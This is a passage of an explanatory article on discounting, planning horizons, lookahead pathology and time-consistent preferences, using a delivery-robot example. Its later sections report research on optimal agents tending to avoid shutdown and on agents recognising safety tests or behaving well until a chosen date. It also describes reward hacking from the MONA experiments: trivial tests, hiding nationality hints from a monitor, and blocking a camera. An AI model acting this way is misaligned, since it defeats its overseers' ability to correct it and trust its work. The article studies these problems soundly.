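| Singh's early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Original developers' version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
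| Random actions, no model | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose as the model's error fell when the goals were near, but the least accurate model was clearly the best for far goals. With 50 steps, the planners using the two more accurate models overshot the far goals and ended up further from them, on average, than an agent moving at random. Singh suggests that an accurate model may lead the planner to choose extreme actions, because the planner scores a simulated plan only by where it ends, but he didn't test this.

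The result comes from 50 attempts per entry and one training run per model. The least accurate version predicted from one past frame and the others from three, which might explain the difference. The test shows that a designer can't rely on one-step error to choose a model for long plans. It doesn't show how far the planner should simulate, because it changed the distance to the goal.

Coarse time steps added to the error here. Each step of the model covers five steps in the arena, and the planner has to repeat one action for all five. The corrected version's error was 0.068 when it received the five separate actions from the recordings and 0.116 when it received a single repeated action.

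### When deeper search chooses worse moves

A planner can do worse by looking further ahead, even if it knows the rules perfectly. Chess programs usually can't search to the end of the game, so they estimate who is winning at the cut-off. The standard method, *minimax*, then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them. Deeper search usually improves play, and Nguyen and Ramanujan describe it as a key reason for Deep Blue's success. But Nau (1980) showed in *Pathology on Game Trees* that in an infinite class of games, deeper search makes the program's decisions more and more random, an effect called *lookahead pathology*.

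Looking further ahead can make a program's evaluation less accurate. Suppose a program misjudges 10% of positions, and its errors are independent. The opponent has three possible replies, and the program is winning after all of them. If the program evaluates the current position directly, it is wrong 10% of the time. If it looks one move deeper, it wrongly concludes that it is losing whenever it misjudges the position after at least one of the replies, which happens 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time.

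Searching deeper can also help. If one of the three replies wins for the opponent, the program is wrong only if it misjudges that reply and judges the other two correctly, which happens 8% of the time. Whether deeper search helps overall depends on how often each kind of position comes up.

Pathology is less likely in most real games because neighbouring positions are alike and some wins are visible well before the end. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran a program with each of two evaluation methods. Minimax behaved pathologically with the method that recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that recognised them at various levels.

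*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports pathological situations, where looking further ahead leads to worse decisions, in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and the one-player sliding-tile 8-puzzle. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, pathology is strongest when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and the evaluation has only a few possible scores. Pathology wasn't a widespread problem in real games.

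Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that it can affect UCT as well. They built artificial games where every position is a win for one side. A setting called the *critical rate* gives the chance that a move other than the best one loses a won position. With a critical rate of 1, each winning position has only one winning move.

In these games, UCT can fail even if it evaluates every position perfectly, because it averages over the positions it has visited. The table shows the share of winning positions after the right first move and after the wrong one, when each player always has two moves and the critical rate is 1.

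| Moves from the start | After the right move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The difference between the two moves halves with each extra move. If UCT explores too evenly, most of the positions it visits are deep in the tree, where the two moves look almost the same.

The researchers generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 rounds. With a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse decisions for every combination they tried. With a rate of 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from and UCT explored evenly. With a rate of 0.5, it almost never happened. Minimax also made worse decisions with more search, particularly at rates of 0.7 and above.

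Nguyen and Ramanujan used a strong chess program to estimate the critical rate in a sample of chess positions, and found that it was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of them. But the rate varies during a chess game, while it stays fixed in their artificial games, and they didn't test whether UCT gets worse with more search in chess.

They recommend testing a planner with different amounts of search before using it widely. For the yard robot, this would mean running the same deliveries with several simulation lengths and computing budgets, then keeping the combination that safely delivers the most parcels, even if the processor could handle a longer simulation.

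## Which plans does a patient agent find that an impatient one misses?

Suppose the yard robot can collect a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 after n steps. It should wait if 10γⁿ is greater than 1, where γ is its discount factor. It should therefore wait up to 21 steps if γ = 0.9, 229 steps if γ = 0.99, and 2,301 steps if γ = 0.999.

Making the distant reward larger helps less than one might expect. A reward M times as large is worth waiting for if it comes within

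ln M / (−ln γ)

steps, so each tenfold increase in its size adds the same number of steps, about 22 when γ is 0.9. With that γ, even a reward of a million has to come within 131 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 would wait longer than that for a reward of 10.

An impatient planner may also miss rewards that it would have preferred. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 after 15 steps is worth 2.06 now, about twice as much as an immediate reward of 1, but a simulation that stops at the 10-step horizon never reaches it.

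Monte Carlo tree search can miss distant rewards even without a fixed cut-off, because it runs most of its simulations on options with good average results. A reward of 10 that is 40 steps away adds 6.7 to a simulation's result when γ is 0.99, but only 0.15 when γ is 0.9. With γ at 0.9, even if one simulation reaches the reward, the search will rarely return to that branch. Scoring the finished plans later with γ = 0.99 won't help the owner if the search never produced a plan that reaches the reward.

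### When raising γ changes the choice twice

Raising γ doesn't always move the agent steadily towards more distant rewards. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) shows this with two forks where the left path gives an immediate reward of 10. In the hazard fork, the right path gives 0, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ². In the jackpot fork, the paper's reported values for the right path fit a single reward of 200 after four steps.

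| Discount factor γ | Hazard fork: value of right path | Best choice | Jackpot fork: value of right path | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.0 | Left | 0.3 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10.5 | Right | 1.6 | Left |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | Right | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10.5 | Right | 48.0 | Right |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | Left | 81.9 | Right |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | Left | 131.2 | Right |

In the jackpot fork, the agent takes the right-hand path at every γ above about 0.47. In the hazard fork, it goes right only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent in that range is patient enough to pursue the 50 but discounts the penalty one step later too heavily to avoid it.

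Suppose the owner judges the hazard fork with γ = 0.99, so that the left path is worth 10 and the right path about 0.5. A planner with γ = 0 correctly takes the left path, although it ignores everything after the first reward. A planner with γ = 0.5 takes the right path and loses 95% of the achievable value. The horizon term in Jiang and colleagues' upper bound on the loss shrinks steadily as γ rises, but the actual loss can increase. An engineer who raises γ until the plan first changes therefore can't assume that the new plan is better.

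Samiei and colleagues also trained agents to collect 40 rewards in a grid. The best horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards were close together and 32 when they were spread out. In another task, a large reward disappeared after a time limit, and the best horizon was 128 steps. The researchers then built an agent that learns values for ten discount factors at once and learns how to weight them in each state. It collected the large reward in all ten runs, but in five of them it gave more weight to discount factors that did worse on their own, and it was less consistent at collecting the remaining small rewards.

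### Investment, resources and open options

A patient agent's best plan often starts with steps that earn nothing. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step from deliveries, or it can spend k steps clearing a blocked shortcut and then earn 2 per step forever. Clearing the shortcut is worthwhile if

γᵏ × 2/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ)

which means that γᵏ has to be above 1/2. If the work takes ten steps, γ has to be above 0.933.

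Keeping options open works the same way. Suppose the robot can settle in a bay with one kind of job, or drive for k steps to a junction where it can choose between two kinds. It doesn't yet know what the jobs are worth, but each kind gives a fixed reward per step that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The reward from one kind averages 1/2, and the better of two averages 2/3, so the junction is worth the drive if γᵏ is above 3/4.

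The table shows the longest delay that is worthwhile in each case.

| What the agent gains by waiting | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward of 10 instead of 1 | 21 steps | 229 steps | 2,301 steps |
| Twice the income from then on | 6 steps | 68 steps | 692 steps |
| A choice of two kinds of job instead of one | 2 steps | 28 steps | 287 steps |

Resources such as battery charge, money or computing power are useful for many different goals, so an agent that can wait for the benefits may do best to acquire them first, whatever it wants to do later. These calculations assume that the agent's forecasts are right, and errors in its model can distort its plans in more ways when γ is high.

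### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Some researchers argue that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek resources and power whatever their final goals are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They define the power of a state s as

[(1 − γ)/γ] × E[ V(s, γ) − R(s) ]

V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E averages over possible reward functions. Power is roughly the average reward per step that the agent could get from the next step on if given a random goal. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, and a state where it can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3. These are the same figures as for the robot's jobs.

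Turner and colleagues also define what it means for an action to be best for "most" goals. They take any reward function and rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way. An action tends to be optimal if it is best for at least as many of these rearrangements as the alternative is.

For example, suppose the robot can switch itself off for good or park permanently in one of three bays. These four final states give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step in some order, and no other state gives any reward. Switching off gives the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so if the robot cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, staying on is best in the other 18.

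The main theorem generalises this to agents that maximise average reward (γ = 1). It compares two groups of situations that an agent could stay in permanently, neither of which shares states with the remaining situations. If one group contains a copy of the other, at least as many rearrangements of the reward function make it optimal to end up in the larger group as in the smaller one. Since an agent that has been shut down can't reach any other situation, Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal average-reward agents tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying away from the ghosts, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

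The theorem doesn't cover γ below 1, and the parking example shows that a lower γ can change which plan is best. Suppose the robot can switch off at once, but the bays are 20 steps away. With γ = 0.99, staying on is still best in 18 cases out of 24. With γ = 0.9, the reward for a bay would have to be more than eight times the reward for switching off, so switching off is best in all 24.

Turner and colleagues have a result that holds for every γ, but its conditions are much harder to meet. The possible futures after one action must contain an exact copy of the possible futures after the other, with the same timing. They only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

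### Does the theorem apply to trained systems?

The proofs apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent sees the whole state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later extended the power result to policies within a small margin of the optimum, but a trained system may fall well outside that margin.

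Counting rearrangements equally is also a poor guide to which goals a system will have, because designers don't assign rewards to states at random. The owner of the yard robot could reward it highly for switching off when told to. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they think it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

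Optimal agents don't always seek power in the formal sense. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. A few very good possibilities can raise a state's average value without making it the best destination for most goals.

A bounded agent may also be unable to use the options it has. Turner and colleagues describe a state with an astronomically large number of actions, only two of which lead to special places. An optimal agent gains power there because it knows which two to take, but an agent that has to find them by trial and error almost certainly never will. Similarly, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody has the power to win the lottery because nobody knows which policy that is.

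The theorem is therefore good evidence that an agent can avoid shutdown without a survival instinct, simply because it is planning for a distant goal, but it is weak evidence about how often trained systems will avoid shutdown. It also doesn't show that an agent with more options would take options away from people, which Turner and colleagues list as an open question.

### Restricting long-term planners

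*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes that governments should prevent developers from building sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, meaning AI systems that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Such a system has a strong incentive to take control away from people who can withhold its reward, if it gets the chance.

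They also argue that safety tests can't solve the problem. A capable agent may behave well because it recognises the test, and a test that gives it a real chance to escape is itself dangerous. Their proposal therefore includes mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents. According to a press release, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), they didn't believe the systems of the time were capable enough to be an existential danger.

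A regulator would need to identify the dangerous agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) notes that the only specific measure Cohen and colleagues suggest is the amount of computation used in training. This misses agents that get much of their ability from searching and reasoning after training. Computation after training is hard to measure, because an agent can store results for later use, or many copies can work on the same problem.

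Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions are very low-risk, regulators could allow sequences of T. One advantage is that an agent's actions are easier to observe than the state of the whole world.

But an agent that may take only five actions can still choose them for their effects years later, and a single action might start a program that runs for months. Gradually increasing T also provides only limited reassurance. In the hazard fork, the right path looks excellent until its last step, and Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date it has chosen in advance.

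### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Developers could also train agents to be less far-sighted, but an agent with γ = 0 won't do anything useful that takes more than one step to produce a reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") by letting an overseer supply the foresight.

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to higher rewards at any later step. MONA rates each action only by its immediate reward and an approval score for how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The overseer must give this score without seeing what the action led to. This resembles a planner that simulates one step and adds an estimate of the next state's value, except that the overseer supplies the estimate.

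The aim is to prevent *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. MONA targets hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a test now to pass it more easily later. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned reward for passing the tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, and the resulting programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better programs.
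- **Deciding on loans.** A model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on the decisions.
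- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a small grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the task ended when a camera saw this happen. Agents with a long horizon used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In the box experiment, the researchers also tested horizons between the two extremes. When they added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. But even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the hack.

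These results support the method's basic logic, but both language-model tests had only two steps. The evidence for longer tasks comes from a toy grid.

MONA also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers didn't recommend using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought the risks from those systems were too limited to justify the lost performance.

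The method doesn't stop hacks that need only one step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. An agent could also learn to win approval by misleading the overseer. In the loan task, the hints about nationality came back when the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from it.

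Finally, short-sighted training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. MONA removes only one incentive to pursue long plans, and a language model may have learned to pursue them in its other training.

### Patience makes cooperation possible

Impatience also has drawbacks when agents deal with each other repeatedly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets 0.

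Now suppose the game has no known last round, and both players use *permanent retaliation*. They cooperate until someone betrays, then betray in every later round. A player who always cooperates gets

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

while a player who betrays now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good as betraying if 3 ≥ 5(1 − γ) + γ, which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/2. With γ = 0.6, for example, cooperating is worth 7.5 and betraying is worth 6.5. With γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and betraying is worth about 5.7.

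The discount factor here can include the chance that the game ends. If a player has a discount factor of 0.95 and each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the relevant γ is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, still well above the threshold.

The players also need to notice a betrayal. If noticing takes m rounds, the betrayer collects 5 in each of those rounds, and cooperation requires γᵐ ≥ 1/2. With a delay of ten rounds, γ must be at least 0.933. Two robots sharing a yard may therefore need to spend some computation on watching each other.

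Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Betraying in every round remains an equilibrium at any γ, since neither player gains by being the only one to cooperate. If players retaliate permanently, one accidental betrayal ends cooperation forever.

### When thinking uses up the prize

Thinking delays rewards, so an agent that discounts can also lose more by searching for the best action than it gains by finding it. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) adds this effect to game theory by multiplying a player's payoff by γᵗ if the player computes for t steps before acting, where γ is now the discount factor per step of computation.

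The main example is a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. In standard game theory, Bob always wins because he can find the factors by trying all the possibilities. In practice, factoring a large number may take longer than anyone can wait.

Suppose Bob's payoff halves with every second of computation. If he gives up immediately, he gets 1. If he finds the factors after one second, he gets 2 × 1/2 = 1, so trying isn't worthwhile if he needs longer than that. If he finds them after ten seconds, he gets only about 0.002.

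A faster computer has the same effect as more patience. Fortnow and Santhanam compare two players whose payoffs halve every second. One has a computer that does a million operations per second, and the other has one that does a trillion. A calculation of ten million operations takes the slower player ten seconds, by which time the payoff has shrunk by 99.9%. The faster player finishes in ten microseconds and loses almost nothing.

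One might expect faster computers to let Bob win eventually, but Alice can use hers to send longer numbers. Fortnow and Santhanam study the limit in which both computers become ever faster and Bob's speed grows as a fixed power of Alice's. The outcome depends on how hard factoring is:

- **If factoring is easy on average**, meaning that some method factors nearly all the numbers Alice can quickly generate in polynomial time, Bob wins in every equilibrium, provided his speed grows fast enough relative to hers.
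- **If factoring is hard on average**, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sends a long random number, Bob gives up at once, and Alice wins.

Most experts believe that factoring is hard, and widely used encryption depends on it, but nobody has proved it.

The same reasoning applies to chess. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) gives a win a payoff of 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1, with a discount factor of 1 − 10⁻¹² per step. By the formula for waiting times, a certain win that takes more than about 4.6 trillion steps to compute is worth less than resigning immediately. Searching the whole game would take far longer, so perfect play is no longer an equilibrium. Fortnow suggests but does not prove that a player should search a small part of the game and stop when the gain from further search no longer makes up for the discount.

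Discounting computation time can also create an equilibrium in games that otherwise have none. In one such game, two players each name a whole number and the larger wins 100. Without discounting, each player can always gain by naming a larger number. Fortnow and Santhanam find that with discounting there is an equilibrium in which both players take so long to write down huge numbers that their payoffs shrink to almost nothing. In Fortnow's earlier version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. Each names 1 if the other is the expected program and otherwise tries to outbid it, so they split the prize and lose little of it to discounting.

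The value of computation subtracts a fixed amount for each computation, such as the battery charge the robot uses for a simulation, so higher stakes justify more thinking. Discounting computing time instead reduces the payoff by a proportion. If payoffs halve every second, an extra tenth of a second of thinking reduces the payoff by about 7%, however large it is. Multiplying every payoff by 100 therefore makes no difference to how long the robot should think.

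## Which discount functions let an agent keep to its own plans?

The examples so far have used *exponential* (or *geometric*) *discounting*, which multiplies a reward's weight by the same γ for each step of delay. People often behave as if they used a different curve. For example, many start saving for Christmas early in the year, then spend the money on a summer holiday. The economist Robert Strotz described this pattern in the 1950s, as Dasgupta and Maskin recount in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005).

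The savers made the best plan by their January preferences, but by July they preferred something else, perhaps without having learned anything new. An agent is *time-consistent* if, provided it has learned nothing new, it still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out. This depends on its *discount function*, the rule that gives each future reward its weight.

### A plan that reverses itself

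Under *hyperbolic discounting*, a reward t days away has the weight

1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means less patience. The table shows how an agent with k = 0.2 compares a reward of 10 with a reward of 15 that comes five days later. The last two columns show the same comparison for an exponential agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per day.

| Days until the reward of 10 | Hyperbolic: value of 10 | Hyperbolic: value of 15 | Exponential: value of 10 | Exponential: value of 15 |
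|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.43 | 1.88 | 2.15 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 5.99 | 6.95 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 7.74 | 8.98 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 10.00 | 11.61 |

The hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 15, becomes indifferent five days before the smaller reward, and then takes the 10. It reverses because a one-day delay matters much more when the reward is near. Delaying a reward from today to tomorrow lowers its weight by 17%, but delaying it from day 30 to day 31 lowers it by only 3%.

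For the exponential agent, the reward of 15 is always worth 1.16 times as much as the reward of 10, because the ratio of their values, 15γ⁵/10, doesn't depend on how far away they are. An exponential agent with γ above about 0.922 therefore always prefers the 15, and one with a lower γ always prefers the 10.

A hyperbolic agent can also put off a good plan forever. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, gave a simulated agent two options: take a reward of 4 at any step, or forgo it for six steps in a row to earn 1,000. At one of the 11 settings of k they tried, the hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take one more 4 and then start the six steps toward the 1,000. It never started them and earned 792 in 200 steps, while a patient agent earned 33,000. Exponential agents always followed the plan they had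 made one step earlier.

This illustrates procrastination clearly but is weak evidence about when it happens. According to the paper's formula, an agent with that setting should have started on the 1,000 immediately, so errors in its tree search probably contributed to the delay.

### Exactly which functions are consistent

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give the precise condition. Let wₛ(t) be the weight that an agent gives at time s to a reward at time t. The agent is time consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each s, there is a number aₛ such that

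wₛ(t) = aₛ × w₁(t) for every t from s onwards

So the agent can change its weights over time without changing how it ranks plans, as long as it multiplies them all by the same positive number. If the ratio between the weights of two dates changes, the agent will later reverse its ranking of some pair of rewards on those dates.

Many discount functions depend only on the delay, and of these only exponential discounting meets the condition, as Strotz had already shown. The ratio of tomorrow's weight to today's must be the same as it was yesterday, when both dates were one day further away. Each extra day of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same number, γ.

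If a reward's weight depends only on the date it arrives, an agent can keep to its plans whatever curve the weights follow. Suppose the weight is 1/t², where t is the agent's age in days when the reward arrives. A reward of 10 on day 5 is then worth 0.4 and a reward of 15 on day 10 is worth 0.15, so the agent prefers the 10. If the same rewards arrive on days 30 and 35, they are worth 0.0111 and 0.0122, so it prefers the 15. The agent becomes more patient with age, but it never changes its mind about either choice, because each date's weight stays the same.

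An agent that counts only the rewards within a fixed number of steps, as many planners do, fails the condition because the cut-off moves forward with the agent. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. If it counts only the present step and the next one, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 waits until the third step and collects 3/4.

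Lattimore and Hutter say that such serious failures seem rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little, judged by the standard it held at its first step. An exponential agent therefore loses little from rounding errors in γ, or from cutting off its simulation at a distant enough point.

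### What an agent can do if it foresees its own reversal

An agent that expects to change its mind can bind itself in advance. Strotz's savers could put their money in a Christmas account that didn't allow early withdrawals. Dasgupta and Maskin also cite experiments in which pigeons learned to commit themselves to waiting for a reward. When the 10 is 30 days away, the hyperbolic agent in the example above values the 15 at 1.88 and the 10 at 1.43, so it should give up as much as 0.45 to remove the option of taking the 10.

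An agent that cannot commit to a plan can still take its later choices into account when it plans. Economists call an agent that does this *sophisticated*. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) contrasts a sophisticated agent with a smoker who keeps planning to quit but never does. A sophisticated smoker would look for a rule she would never want to break later.

Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 and continue. It can then take 3 at the second step, or take 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. At the first step, the agent weights the rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it weights the rewards at the second and third steps by 3 and 1.

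| Rewards | Value at the first step | Value at the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | – |
| 1, then 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, then 1, then 3 | 9 | 6 |

The last plan looks best at the first step, but at the second step the agent would drop it and take the 3. A naive agent therefore ends up with a plan worth 5. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the second step, foresees this, and takes the 4, which is worth 8.

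Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent can always find a policy that none of its later selves would want to depart from, as long as total discounted value stays finite in a suitable sense. But there can be several such policies. For the agent that counts two steps, one policy collects the reward at odd-numbered steps, giving 1/2, and another collects it at even-numbered steps, giving 2/3. The agent must also know how its weights will change, and working backwards takes computation. A consistent discount function is the better solution when the designer can choose one.

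### Which horizon suits an agent with no fixed lifetime?

An agent can keep to its plans with any discount weights fixed by date, so consistency alone doesn't determine which weights to choose. Hutter (2003) faced this choice in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* when he defined AIXI, a theoretical agent meant to do well in any environment that a computer could simulate. AIXI would need unlimited computation, but even then someone has to choose its horizon, and Hutter considers several options.

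The simplest discount function gives the agent a fixed lifetime of m steps and weights every step equally until the end. This is right if the designer knows m. Usually nobody knows it, because people often decide how long to run an agent by looking at its results.

Geometric discounting needs no end date, but γ sets a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the theory gives no way to choose it. Hutter (2006) points out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that every horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. An agent with any γ below 1 may also settle permanently on the worse of two slot machines, because learning more about the other isn't worth the delay.

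Under power-law discounting, such as the weight 1/t² used above, an agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. When the agent is 100 steps old, half of the remaining weight lies within about the next 100 steps, and when it is 1,000 steps old, half lies within about the next 1,000. Hutter remarks that people seem to plan similarly, rarely looking further ahead than the number of years they have lived. But a young agent may miss an important opportunity because its horizon is still short.

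In 2003 Hutter was uncomfortable with this limit and preferred the weight 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number t. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function, but no program can calculate K(t) for every t, so a real planner couldn't use these weights exactly. By 2006 he recommended the weight 1/t².

The last option is to have no finite horizon, but then the agent may never stop preparing. In Hutter's example, an agent must work for √l days in a row to earn l days of holiday, and only holidays give a reward. If it lives for 110 days, it should work for 10 days and then rest for 100, and if it lives for 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and then rest for 10,000. The time spent working grows without limit as the lifetime does, so an immortal agent never takes a holiday. It would do far better to alternate two days of work with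 four days off. Maximising the average reward over unlimited time doesn't reliably prevent such delays, because wasting any finite number of days leaves that average unchanged.

Hutter was unsure whether the choice of discount function matters much once the horizon is long enough. For a bounded agent, geometric discounting has a practical advantage that his analysis of unlimited agents leaves out. The best action depends only on the state, so the yard robot can use the same policy every day. With power-law weights, the best action also depends on the robot's age, so the robot would have to keep recomputing its policy as it aged. The designer would also have to decide whether a robot that inherits another robot's software also inherits that robot's age.

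### How an uncertain risk produces a hyperbolic curve

Ordinary caution can produce a hyperbolic discount curve. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) starts from the risk that a promised reward will disappear before it arrives. If this risk has a constant rate λ per day (its *hazard rate*), the reward survives t days with probability e^(−λt), so an agent that knows λ should discount exponentially.

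If the agent doesn't know λ, it should average the survival probability over the possible rates. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives Sozou's condition for the average to be exactly hyperbolic. One distribution that meets it is the exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). The average is then

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

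where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The curve flattens because the high rates destroy rewards early. If a reward survives for a long time, its hazard rate is probably low, so one more day adds little risk. The same kind of averaging underlies an argument that governments should use lower discount rates for more distant years.

This agent needn't reverse its plans. Suppose both rewards in the first example face the same unknown risk, with k = 0.2, and both survive for the first 30 days. That is evidence of a low hazard rate. By Bayes' rule, the average rate the agent expects falls from k to

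k/(1 + 30k) = 0.2/7 ≈ 0.029 per day

The 15, now five days away, is worth 15/(1 + 5 × 0.029) ≈ 13.1, so the agent still prefers it to the 10. The 15 is still worth 1.31 times as much as the 10, as it was at the start. In Lattimore and Hutter's terms, updating multiplies every remaining weight by the same number. An agent would reverse its preference if it ignored what it had learned and kept k at 0.2.

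Dasgupta and Maskin also conclude that Sozou's model can't explain why people break their plans. They add that survival should make the agent more determined to wait, because it now expects less risk. But the original plan already allowed for this, since the choice only arises if the rewards survive, so an agent that updates exactly is as determined as before.

They point out that "hyperbolic discounting" has two meanings. One concerns different choices made at the same time, such as 10 today against 15 in five days, and 10 in 30 days against 15 in 35. Sozou's agent is hyperbolic in this sense because it prefers the 10 in the first choice and the 15 in the second. The other concerns the same choice made at different times, and only this one involves a reversal of preference.

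Dasgupta and Maskin explain preference reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries have more calories but usually ripen later. Either fruit might ripen early, and at first this chance helps make the blackberries worth waiting for. As days pass without early ripening, both bushes become less promising, but the blackberries lose more because they are worth more. The bird may then do best to switch, and this isn't time inconsistent because the bird is responding to new information. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution turned such switches into urges, which can mislead an animal or a person when the arrival times are unusual. Noisy foresight is another possible source of hyperbolic behaviour.

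### Learning systems with several discount factors

Sozou's averaging also gives a way to build a hyperbolic agent from standard reinforcement learning methods, most of which rely on exponential discounting. The agent learns values for several discount factors and combines them. Fedus and colleagues (2019) represented hyperbolic discounting as such a mixture, with fixed weights, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, according to Samiei and colleagues.

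Mixing exponential discount functions in fixed proportions makes the agent inconsistent, even though each function is consistent alone. An equal mix of γ = 0.5 and γ = 1 gives weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.625 to rewards now, one step away and two steps away. The agent therefore prefers a reward of 13 two steps away to a reward of 10 one step away (8.1 against 7.5). One step later, it takes the 10, because the 13 is then worth only 9.75.

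If the two factors represent possible chances of surviving each step, the agent should give more weight to γ = 1 after surviving a step. The weight on γ = 1 becomes two thirds and the weight on the other factor becomes one third. This makes the 13 worth 10.8, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The multi-factor agent that Samiei and colleagues built also changes the weights on its discount factors, but it does so to predict the total undiscounted reward. The factors therefore help it estimate that reward and don't define what it values. When the researchers gave it three tasks in sequence, it shifted weight to different factors after each change of task and earned 36 to 40 out of a possible 40 in each run.

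### Measuring the time preferences of language models

Researchers have also fitted hyperbolic curves to the choices of language models. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports tests with sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. The researchers worked out how much money now each model valued the same as a later sum, then used these amounts to estimate the discount parameter k. Every model tested discounted more steeply than people do.

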